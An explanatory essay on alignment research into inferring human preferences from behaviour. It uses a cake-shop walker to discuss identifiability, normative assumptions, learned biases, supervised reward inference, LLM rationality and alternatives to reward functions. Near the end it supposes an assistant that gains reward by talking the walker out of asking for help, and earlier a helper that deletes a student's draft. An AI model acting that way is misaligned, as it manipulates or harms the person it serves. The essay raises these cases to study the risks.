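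In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments whose results depend partly on blood pressure. Suppose doctors want to use it for patients who also take another drug, which sets their blood pressure to a particular level. In the original data, 40% of patients were at that level without the drug. The first treatment worked for all of them and the second for half. But nobody has seen how the other 60% would respond if the drug changed their blood pressure. The AI might believe anything about them that is consistent with the data, so it could think the first treatment is up to 80 percentage points better than the second or up to 40 points worse. The observer therefore can't rule out the AI choosing either treatment.

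The uncertainty grows if we relax the assumptions. If the AI is pursuing its own idea of health, and we know only that it counts at least 90% of recovered patients as healthy, it could believe that the first treatment is up to 64 points worse. Watching the AI in several environments narrows the range, and information about the new patients can too. But Bellot and colleagues prove that if the AI knows only that something relevant has changed, and not how, its past behaviour does not let us rule out any decision.

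Observers of the walker have less information, because they don't know the goal and can't assume that the walker chooses well. Suppose a sign in the window announces a new recipe without describing it. The walker might expect a cake they won't regret, or one that will make them ill, and observers can't tell which from years of records about the old recipe.

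## Assumptions that would pin down human preferences

Nobody can tell by watching the walker whether they are a dieter or a cake lover, because both explanations predict the same behaviour every evening. Yet most people who heard about the walker would probably form an opinion at once, and many would agree. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) point out in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, another version of their paper on Occam's razor, that the impossibility results apply to human observers too. People must therefore share some prior beliefs that go beyond simplicity and don't come from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these beliefs *normative assumptions*. They concern which goals people are likely to have and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. The hope is that a few such assumptions, together with enough data, would determine the rest.

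### Charity towards strangers

Philosophers of language faced a similar problem in the 1970s, when Donald Davidson asked how an interpreter could come to understand someone who spoke a completely unknown language. Suppose the speaker utters a sentence whenever it rains. The sentence might mean that it is raining, or it might mean that it is dry, in which case the speaker is always wrong about the weather. Different combinations of meaning and belief fit the same utterances, much as different combinations of reward and planner fit the same behaviour. Davidson's answer was the *principle of charity*, under which the interpreter prefers readings that make the speaker mostly right by the interpreter's own standards. He thought interpretation required this, because we would have no reason to credit someone with beliefs at all if nearly all of them came out false.

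David Lewis imagined an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and has to work out what Karl believes, wants and means. Two of the constraints Lewis proposed are that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does, and that they should be roughly the ones we would have in his place. For example, if Karl's experience would have misled us, we should expect it to have misled him.

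If we require only good reasons for actions, we end up with the greedy pair, since someone who wants to do everything they do always has a reason. Requiring familiar desires excludes the anti-greedy pair, because none of us would want the opposite of everything we did. But it doesn't exclude the dieter or the cake lover, since most of us can imagine wanting to give up cake, or loving it and being shy about eating it in company. An interpreter who happened to be on a diet might favour the dieter. The constraint also works only if the interpreter resembles Karl. A machine could not usefully consider what it would want outside a cake shop unless somebody had already given it human desires.

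Revealed preference theory in economics takes charity to its limit by treating nothing a person chooses as a mistake. In its usual form, the theory still rules out some behaviour, because someone who picks one option when another is available should never make the opposite choice when both are available again. Whether the walker passes this test depends on how the options are described. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists commonly take preferences to compare bundles of goods, whereas most philosophers take them to compare propositions. The walker chooses the slice when alone and no slice when with a friend, so they fail if the goods are simply "a slice" and "no slice", but pass if the options are "cake alone" and "cake in company". With fine enough descriptions, anyone passes, and the theory becomes the greedy pair.

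Rohin Shah made a similar point, also about cake, in a podcast interview with Daniel Filan. Shah imagined a camera that follows someone through the day and sees them eat cake. A system that takes every choice at face value might infer that they don't care about their health. Filan objected that the camera would also see them put on a seatbelt. Shah answered that a system committed to perfect rationality could then conclude that they mind dying in a car crash but not from whatever cake causes. One can always add another variable to explain why they care in one case and not in the other. (Filan also thought such examples were unfair to cake, and that a slice is weak evidence about anyone's attitude to their own lifespan.)

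A more forgiving kind of charity is to assume that people are resource-rational. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, suggest that this assumption may avoid the identifiability problem where a simplicity prior doesn't. An interpreter who makes it looks for people's reasons rather than the shortest mechanism that produces their behaviour, and gives more weight to decisions people have thought about for longer.

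This assumption helps with the walker. They have all afternoon at the office to decide about cake and only a few seconds at the window, so if they leave work intending to walk past the shop, that intention is stronger evidence of what they want than the purchase is. The assumption also excludes the anti-greedy pair, since someone who had thought a choice through wouldn't reliably pick the worse option. It doesn't exclude the greedy pair, because there the walker makes no mistakes that limited thought would have to explain. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that desires should be feasible to compute, but this doesn't exclude the greedy pair either, because its reward takes hardly more computation than the behaviour itself. Long thought also isn't always a sign of what someone wants, since a person can spend an afternoon working out what their doctor would like to hear.

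### Asking people what counts as a mistake

Another option is to give the machine people's judgements about when others are acting irrationally. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree in these judgements, as one would expect if they share normative assumptions.

Armstrong has remarked that two bits of information are enough to exclude all the degenerate pairs. The small cake shop shows how this could work. If people tell the machine that the walker sometimes chooses wrongly, they exclude the indifferent and greedy pairs, which contain no mistakes. If they add that the walker sometimes chooses rightly, they also exclude the anti-greedy pair, in which every choice is a mistake. The dieter and the cake lover remain, and a third judgement, on whether buying cake alone is a lapse, decides between them.

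Real people face far more than two situations. If the walker's choice could be right or wrong in each of 20 more situations, the first two judgements would still leave over a million combinations. In one of them, the walker wanted exactly what they did in every situation but one. Armstrong worries that each new piece of information will exclude some pairs and leave others that are nearly as degenerate. By the time people had excluded them all, they would in effect have specified the sensible pair by hand.

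General judgements would reduce the work. For example, "Food that people buy on impulse and regret is usually a lapse" covers many evenings at once. But it also covers the slice the walker buys on their birthday, so somebody has to supply the exceptions, and there may be many.

Agreement between judges can also be weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose ten friends consider the walker's solitary purchases and seven call them lapses. If the two answers start out equally likely and each friend is independently right 70% of the time, the odds are about 30 to 1 that the purchases are lapses. If all ten grew up in families that disapproved of cake, their agreement may be little more informative than a single opinion, which would give odds of about 2.3 to 1. The 70% is itself a normative assumption, because nobody can check the friends' past judgements against anyone's true reward.

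*Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* traces this agreement to evolved empathy, which can go wrong, as when people explained thunderstorms by supposing that Thor was angry. This explanation felt simple because they knew anger from their own experience, but it is far more complicated than electromagnetism when spelled out in full. The commenter Veedrac replied that an angry Thor would be the only reasonable conclusion if people saw him throwing lightning. That seems fair, and the walker's purchases do come from a mind. But electromagnetism eventually made better predictions than the Thor explanation, whereas the dieter and cake-lover explanations will always make the same predictions.

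If the machine asked the walker instead of the friends, it would need a rule for deciding which of the walker's answers to believe. Armstrong and Mindermann warn against simply adopting people's assessments of their own rationality, because these assessments change with the person's history and with how the question is phrased. After reading an article about sugar, the walker may call last night's slice a lapse, then call it a treat a week later.

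A weaker assumption is that people usually get easy choices right. Alice, the poker player discussed earlier, might want to win Bob's money or to charm him by losing. Armstrong and Mindermann say that in practice we could watch what she does when she already knows his cards. If she calls whenever she knows she will win, we would say she wants the money. But an Alice who wants to lose and always picks the wrong action would do the same, so the observation is informative only if we assume that nobody fails at something so easy.

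For the walker, the easy choice might be an anonymous order form at breakfast, when no cake is in sight and no friend is looking. If they tick "no cake", the assumption favours the dieter. This assumption is one of the more attractive candidates because it excludes many absurd explanations without mentioning cake. Its weakness is that it can be unclear which choices count as easy. A choice made at breakfast is free of temptation, but it also requires the walker to predict how much they would enjoy a slice in the evening, and people are often bad at that.

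### Learning biases where the goal is known

If researchers know what someone is trying to do, they can see where that person goes wrong and use this knowledge to infer the person's goal in cases where it is unknown. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tested this idea on simulated people in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019).

The motivating example is a student who starts writing a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. A noisily rational model can't distinguish a student who underestimated the work from one who wanted to finish late. A model built around temptation might imply that the student enjoys long nights of writing. A machine trying to help could then delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

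Shah and colleagues represented the planner with a *value iteration network*, a neural network whose layers mimic a standard planning algorithm. The network takes a map and a reward function and produces a policy. To reproduce the observed behaviour, they could adjust the network while holding the rewards fixed, or adjust the rewards while holding the network fixed.

They assumed throughout that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. Shah admitted to Filan that it isn't clear what this means, because a planner could follow one rule when a ball is on top of a vase and a different rule otherwise, and technically still be a single planner. In practice, the assumption still relies partly on neural networks' tendency to learn simple functions.

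The researchers then added one of two further assumptions. In the first method, they knew the person's reward in some tasks, trained the planner on those and used it to infer the rewards in the others. In the second, they knew none of the rewards but assumed the person was close to optimal. They trained the planner to imitate an optimal agent and then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

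The simulated people moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. There were six types: one optimal, one that gave in to temptation, one that planned around it, one short-sighted, one overconfident and one underconfident. Each also had a noisy version, making 12 in all. The first method used 7,000 policies with known rewards and inferred the rewards behind another 1,000. To score an inferred reward, Shah and colleagues computed the best plan for it and measured how much of the maximum *true* reward that plan earned.

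| Method | True reward earned, average of all 12 | True reward earned, optimal person | Optimal person's actions predicted on new maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network assumes an optimal person | 67% | 87% | 61% |
| Network assumes a Boltzmann-rational person | 80% | 74% | 60% |
| Planner learned from known rewards | 90% | 87% | 62% |
| Planner and rewards learned together, starting near optimal | 86% | 89% | 64% |
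| Planner and rewards learned together from scratch | 3% | 3% | 72% |
| Exact planning calculation | 72% | 98% | 26% |

In the last two rows, learning everything from scratch gave the best predictions of behaviour but a worthless reward. The exact calculation predicted the fewest actions correctly, yet it recovered the optimal person's reward almost perfectly. All the accuracy figures are low because several actions are often equally good on these maps. Learning from scratch also earned the same 2.6% for all 12 people, which suggests that its rewards hardly depended on what those people did, much as in the indifferent pair.

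Shah and colleagues concluded that learning the biases helps, but that using a neural network as the planner loses more performance than this gains. They measured that loss on the optimal person, where the exact calculation earned 98% and the learned planner 87%. Across all 12 people, the learned planner did better, because the exact calculation earned only 9% when the optimal person became noisy. An exact planner that allowed for noise would presumably have avoided this, but they don't report one. Shah told Filan that he had expected known rewards to help much more than they did, since they give the learner something definite to check its planner against.

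Assuming that people are close to optimal helps less with the walker than with these simulated people. In the small cake shop, an optimal planner already explains everything the walker does if the reward can differ between evenings alone and evenings with a friend. The learner would start at the greedy pair, and nothing in the walker's behaviour would move it away. On the grids, rewards belonged to squares and one planner had to fit thousands of maps, so this explanation wasn't available.

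### From behaviour straight to reward

*Supervised Reward Inference* drops the planner and trains a network on many tasks whose rewards are known. Given some behaviour and a state, the network outputs the reward of that state. On Shah and colleagues' grids, a version of this method came close to the maximum for every type of simulated person. This suggests that much of the earlier loss came from learning a planner and then working backwards through it.

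The method was also tested on a simulated robot arm. In one experiment, the arm reached towards the place where an object should go but never picked the object up. From these gestures, the method inferred a reward good enough to train a policy that closed 82% of the distance to the goal, compared with 90% for a policy trained on the true reward. Standard imitation methods made no progress. In other tests, the arm headed for a systematically wrong place, sometimes the mirror image of the right one. The method could still infer nearly the right reward as long as the error was reversible. Labelled examples therefore make it possible to distinguish a person who always goes the wrong way from one who always goes the right way, which is impossible with unlabelled behaviour.

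The method needs many labels for difficult tasks. When the arm circled a wrong position, 1,280 training tasks with 10,000 labelled states each gave a score of 0.93 for reaching and 0.78 for picking up and placing an object. With 80 tasks and 100 labelled states each, the scores were 0.50 and 0.02. If the labelled states didn't cover the places a policy might explore, the policy sometimes exploited errors in the inferred reward.

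In theory, with enough data and a flexible enough network, the inferred reward is guaranteed to approach the average of the possible rewards, weighted by how probable each is given the behaviour. This holds only if the behaviour comes from the same distribution in training and in use. Suppose the training set contains 1,000 people who buy cake when alone but never with friends, and researchers somehow know that 800 of them are dieters and 200 are cake lovers. The walker behaves exactly like all of them, so the method gives buying cake alone a reward of 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 1 = −0.6 and advises against it. If the researchers had recruited fewer dieters, the method might have given the opposite advice.

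### Whether a bias carries over

Most of the walker's goals are unknown, so the approach depends on the walker making similar mistakes in tasks where the goal is known and tasks where it isn't. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, because people may have habits specific to certain kinds of task.

In this example, a rough laboratory estimate of the walker's discounting would be good enough to advise them, provided that they really are tempted by cake and don't just enjoy buying it on impulse. Suppose a laboratory task shows that the walker discounts hyperbolically with k = 1. As before, regret is −10, β is 1 and the walker buys cake on 70% of evenings, so each slice leaves them worse off by 4.15. If temptation is much weaker at the shop, with k = 0.2, each slice still leaves them worse off by 0.82. The advice changes only if k at the shop is below about 0.09.

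Laboratory tasks can't settle that last point, because the experimenter assigns the goal. If participants pursue something else they enjoy, that counts as an error, so a Lunar Lander player who crashes for fun is indistinguishable from one who crashes by accident.

Paying participants makes it more likely that they want what the experimenter thinks they want. Filan described a way to do this with lottery tickets. Two tickets give twice the chance of winning as one, so they are worth exactly twice as much to anyone who maximises expected utility, whereas twice as much money isn't necessarily worth twice as much. But assuming that participants maximise expected utility rules out the distorted probabilities of prospect theory, so the design makes their goal known by assuming away a bias that researchers might want to measure.

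### Language models as carriers of everyday psychology

Language models are trained on a lot of text in which people explain, excuse and criticise each other's behaviour. If the shared assumptions are in that text, people may not need to write them down. Armstrong has suggested that a system which already understands human concepts might need only a short instruction, such as to take a collection of psychology research as roughly true. A commenter asked whether an intelligent human reader would extract the right assumptions from that instruction. The doubt is reasonable, since psychologists disagree about many biases.

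*Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really Are* (Ryan Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared the answers of several models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, with a large set of human choices between gambles. Whether the models were simulating people or predicting them, their answers were closer to expected value theory than people's choices were. When the models judged what someone's choice revealed about their preferences, their answers correlated strongly with human judgements, because people also tend to expect others to be rational.

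A model that makes the same inferences as people is a good source of shared human judgement, including any flaws in it. A model that overestimates how rational people are will tend to interpret mistakes as preferences. Given only the fact that the walker keeps buying cake, it may infer that they want cake. The models behind these two results are now well out of date, and models trained on records of human choices, such as Centaur, may predict people better. But such records can correct a model's predictions without identifying which choices were mistakes.

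A model's own rationality is separate from its ability to predict human irrationality. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) tested models with questionnaires from fields such as psychology, economics and game theory, and found that they were more inclined to cooperate than people are, and more similar to one another. A model could do well on all of these tests and still predict that its users give in to temptation.

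Language models seem to learn how people use words such as "helpful" or "honest", which mix description with approval. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argued in 2024 that language models would be poor models of people on their own. They suggested using this knowledge of words inside a more structured model of how people decide.

### Giving up a single reward function

All the proposals so far try to find the right reward function. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that people have one. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that a single number for each outcome leaves those reasons out.

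In their alternative, a decision has three stages. The person evaluates the options separately by each value that matters, weighs those evaluations against each other as far as possible, and then acts. For the walker, the values might be pleasure, health and being good company. Sometimes the second stage doesn't produce a ranking. In one of their examples, someone must choose between staying in a democracy, where they face a serious risk of poverty, and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. This person may prefer neither option without being indifferent between them.

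A small bonus can distinguish indifference from an inability to compare. If the walker were indifferent between cake and a clear conscience, adding a free coffee to the cake would make them choose it. If they can't compare the two, the coffee may not change their choice. A Boltzmann-rational model with β = 1 can't represent this distinction. It converts purchases on 70% of evenings into an advantage of 0.85 for cake, and a machine that relied on this number would order cake every time. If the machine allowed for a gap in the walker's preferences, it could leave the choice to them.

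Defenders of reward functions argue that any task an intelligent agent can accomplish amounts to maximising reward. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that this works only if each state includes all the relevant history. For instance, whether the walker is keeping a promise to a friend depends on what the walker said last week. A reward function can score whole histories instead, but that allows even more rewards that merely restate the behaviour, as the greedy pair's reward does.

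They acknowledge that any representation of preferences involves a trade-off between how much it can express and how easy it is to learn. Allowing for gaps in preferences involves the same trade-off, because the observer then has to consider one more explanation of the walker's evenings in addition to all the earlier ones.

According to an older argument, rational agents can't have such gaps. Suppose the walker can't rank an evening walk against cake, with or without coffee, but prefers cake with coffee to cake alone. They might swap cake with coffee for the walk, then the walk for plain cake, and end up with something worse than they started with. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite replies showing that agents can avoid this by never accepting an option worse than one they have already turned down. The reply seems sound, although it requires the walker to remember what they turned down.

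Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't reject learned rewards for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people are usually willing to weigh quality against cost. They are concerned about assistants that help someone across many situations over a long time. If such an assistant has a different reward for each situation and adds the rewards up, it can gain by influencing what the person asks for. Suppose it receives a reward of 1 when the walker asks for cake and gets it, and 0.6 when they ask for help to resist. Seven requests for cake and three for help total 8.8, while ten requests for cake total 10, so the assistant gains by talking the walker out of asking for help. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose making the assistant unable to rank one sequence of requests against another, but accept that it is unclear how to build this at scale.

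The assistant also cannot always rely on what the walker would want if better informed. This works when preferences change because someone has learned something. But if years of living near the shop have given the walker a stronger taste for cake, the new preference is no better informed than the old one, and somebody has to decide whether the change was legitimate.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore want AI systems to follow standards suited to their social roles, such as those of a good assistant, which the people affected would negotiate and agree on. Those people would have to decide how an assistant should treat someone who buys cake and regrets it, but not whether the walker's purchases are lapses. They might agree, for example, that it should order cake when asked and mention last night's regret only if the walker has told it to. That is probably easier to agree on than the contents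 of the walker's mind. But part of the appeal of inferring goals was that an assistant could plan the walker's evenings better than the walker does, and an assistant that follows such a rule won't necessarily do that.

Filan and Shah had earlier disagreed about how broad an assistant's task should be. Filan preferred systems with a definite job, such as planning a city, partly because people can check whether they have done it. Shah thought the core of being helpful is much the same in every task: learning what someone wants, asking when unsure, and asking only when it matters. He expected inference from watching people to supply only a small part of this, and said he wouldn't bet on his own paper mattering for advanced AI. He also thought people can tell whether their personal assistants are any good, though Filan suspected this is because they give them specific jobs, such as doing their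 taxes. It is easier to check whether an assistant ordered the cake it was told to order than whether the walker's evenings have improved. Friends who disagree about whether the cake was a lapse will probably also disagree about whether the evenings are better.
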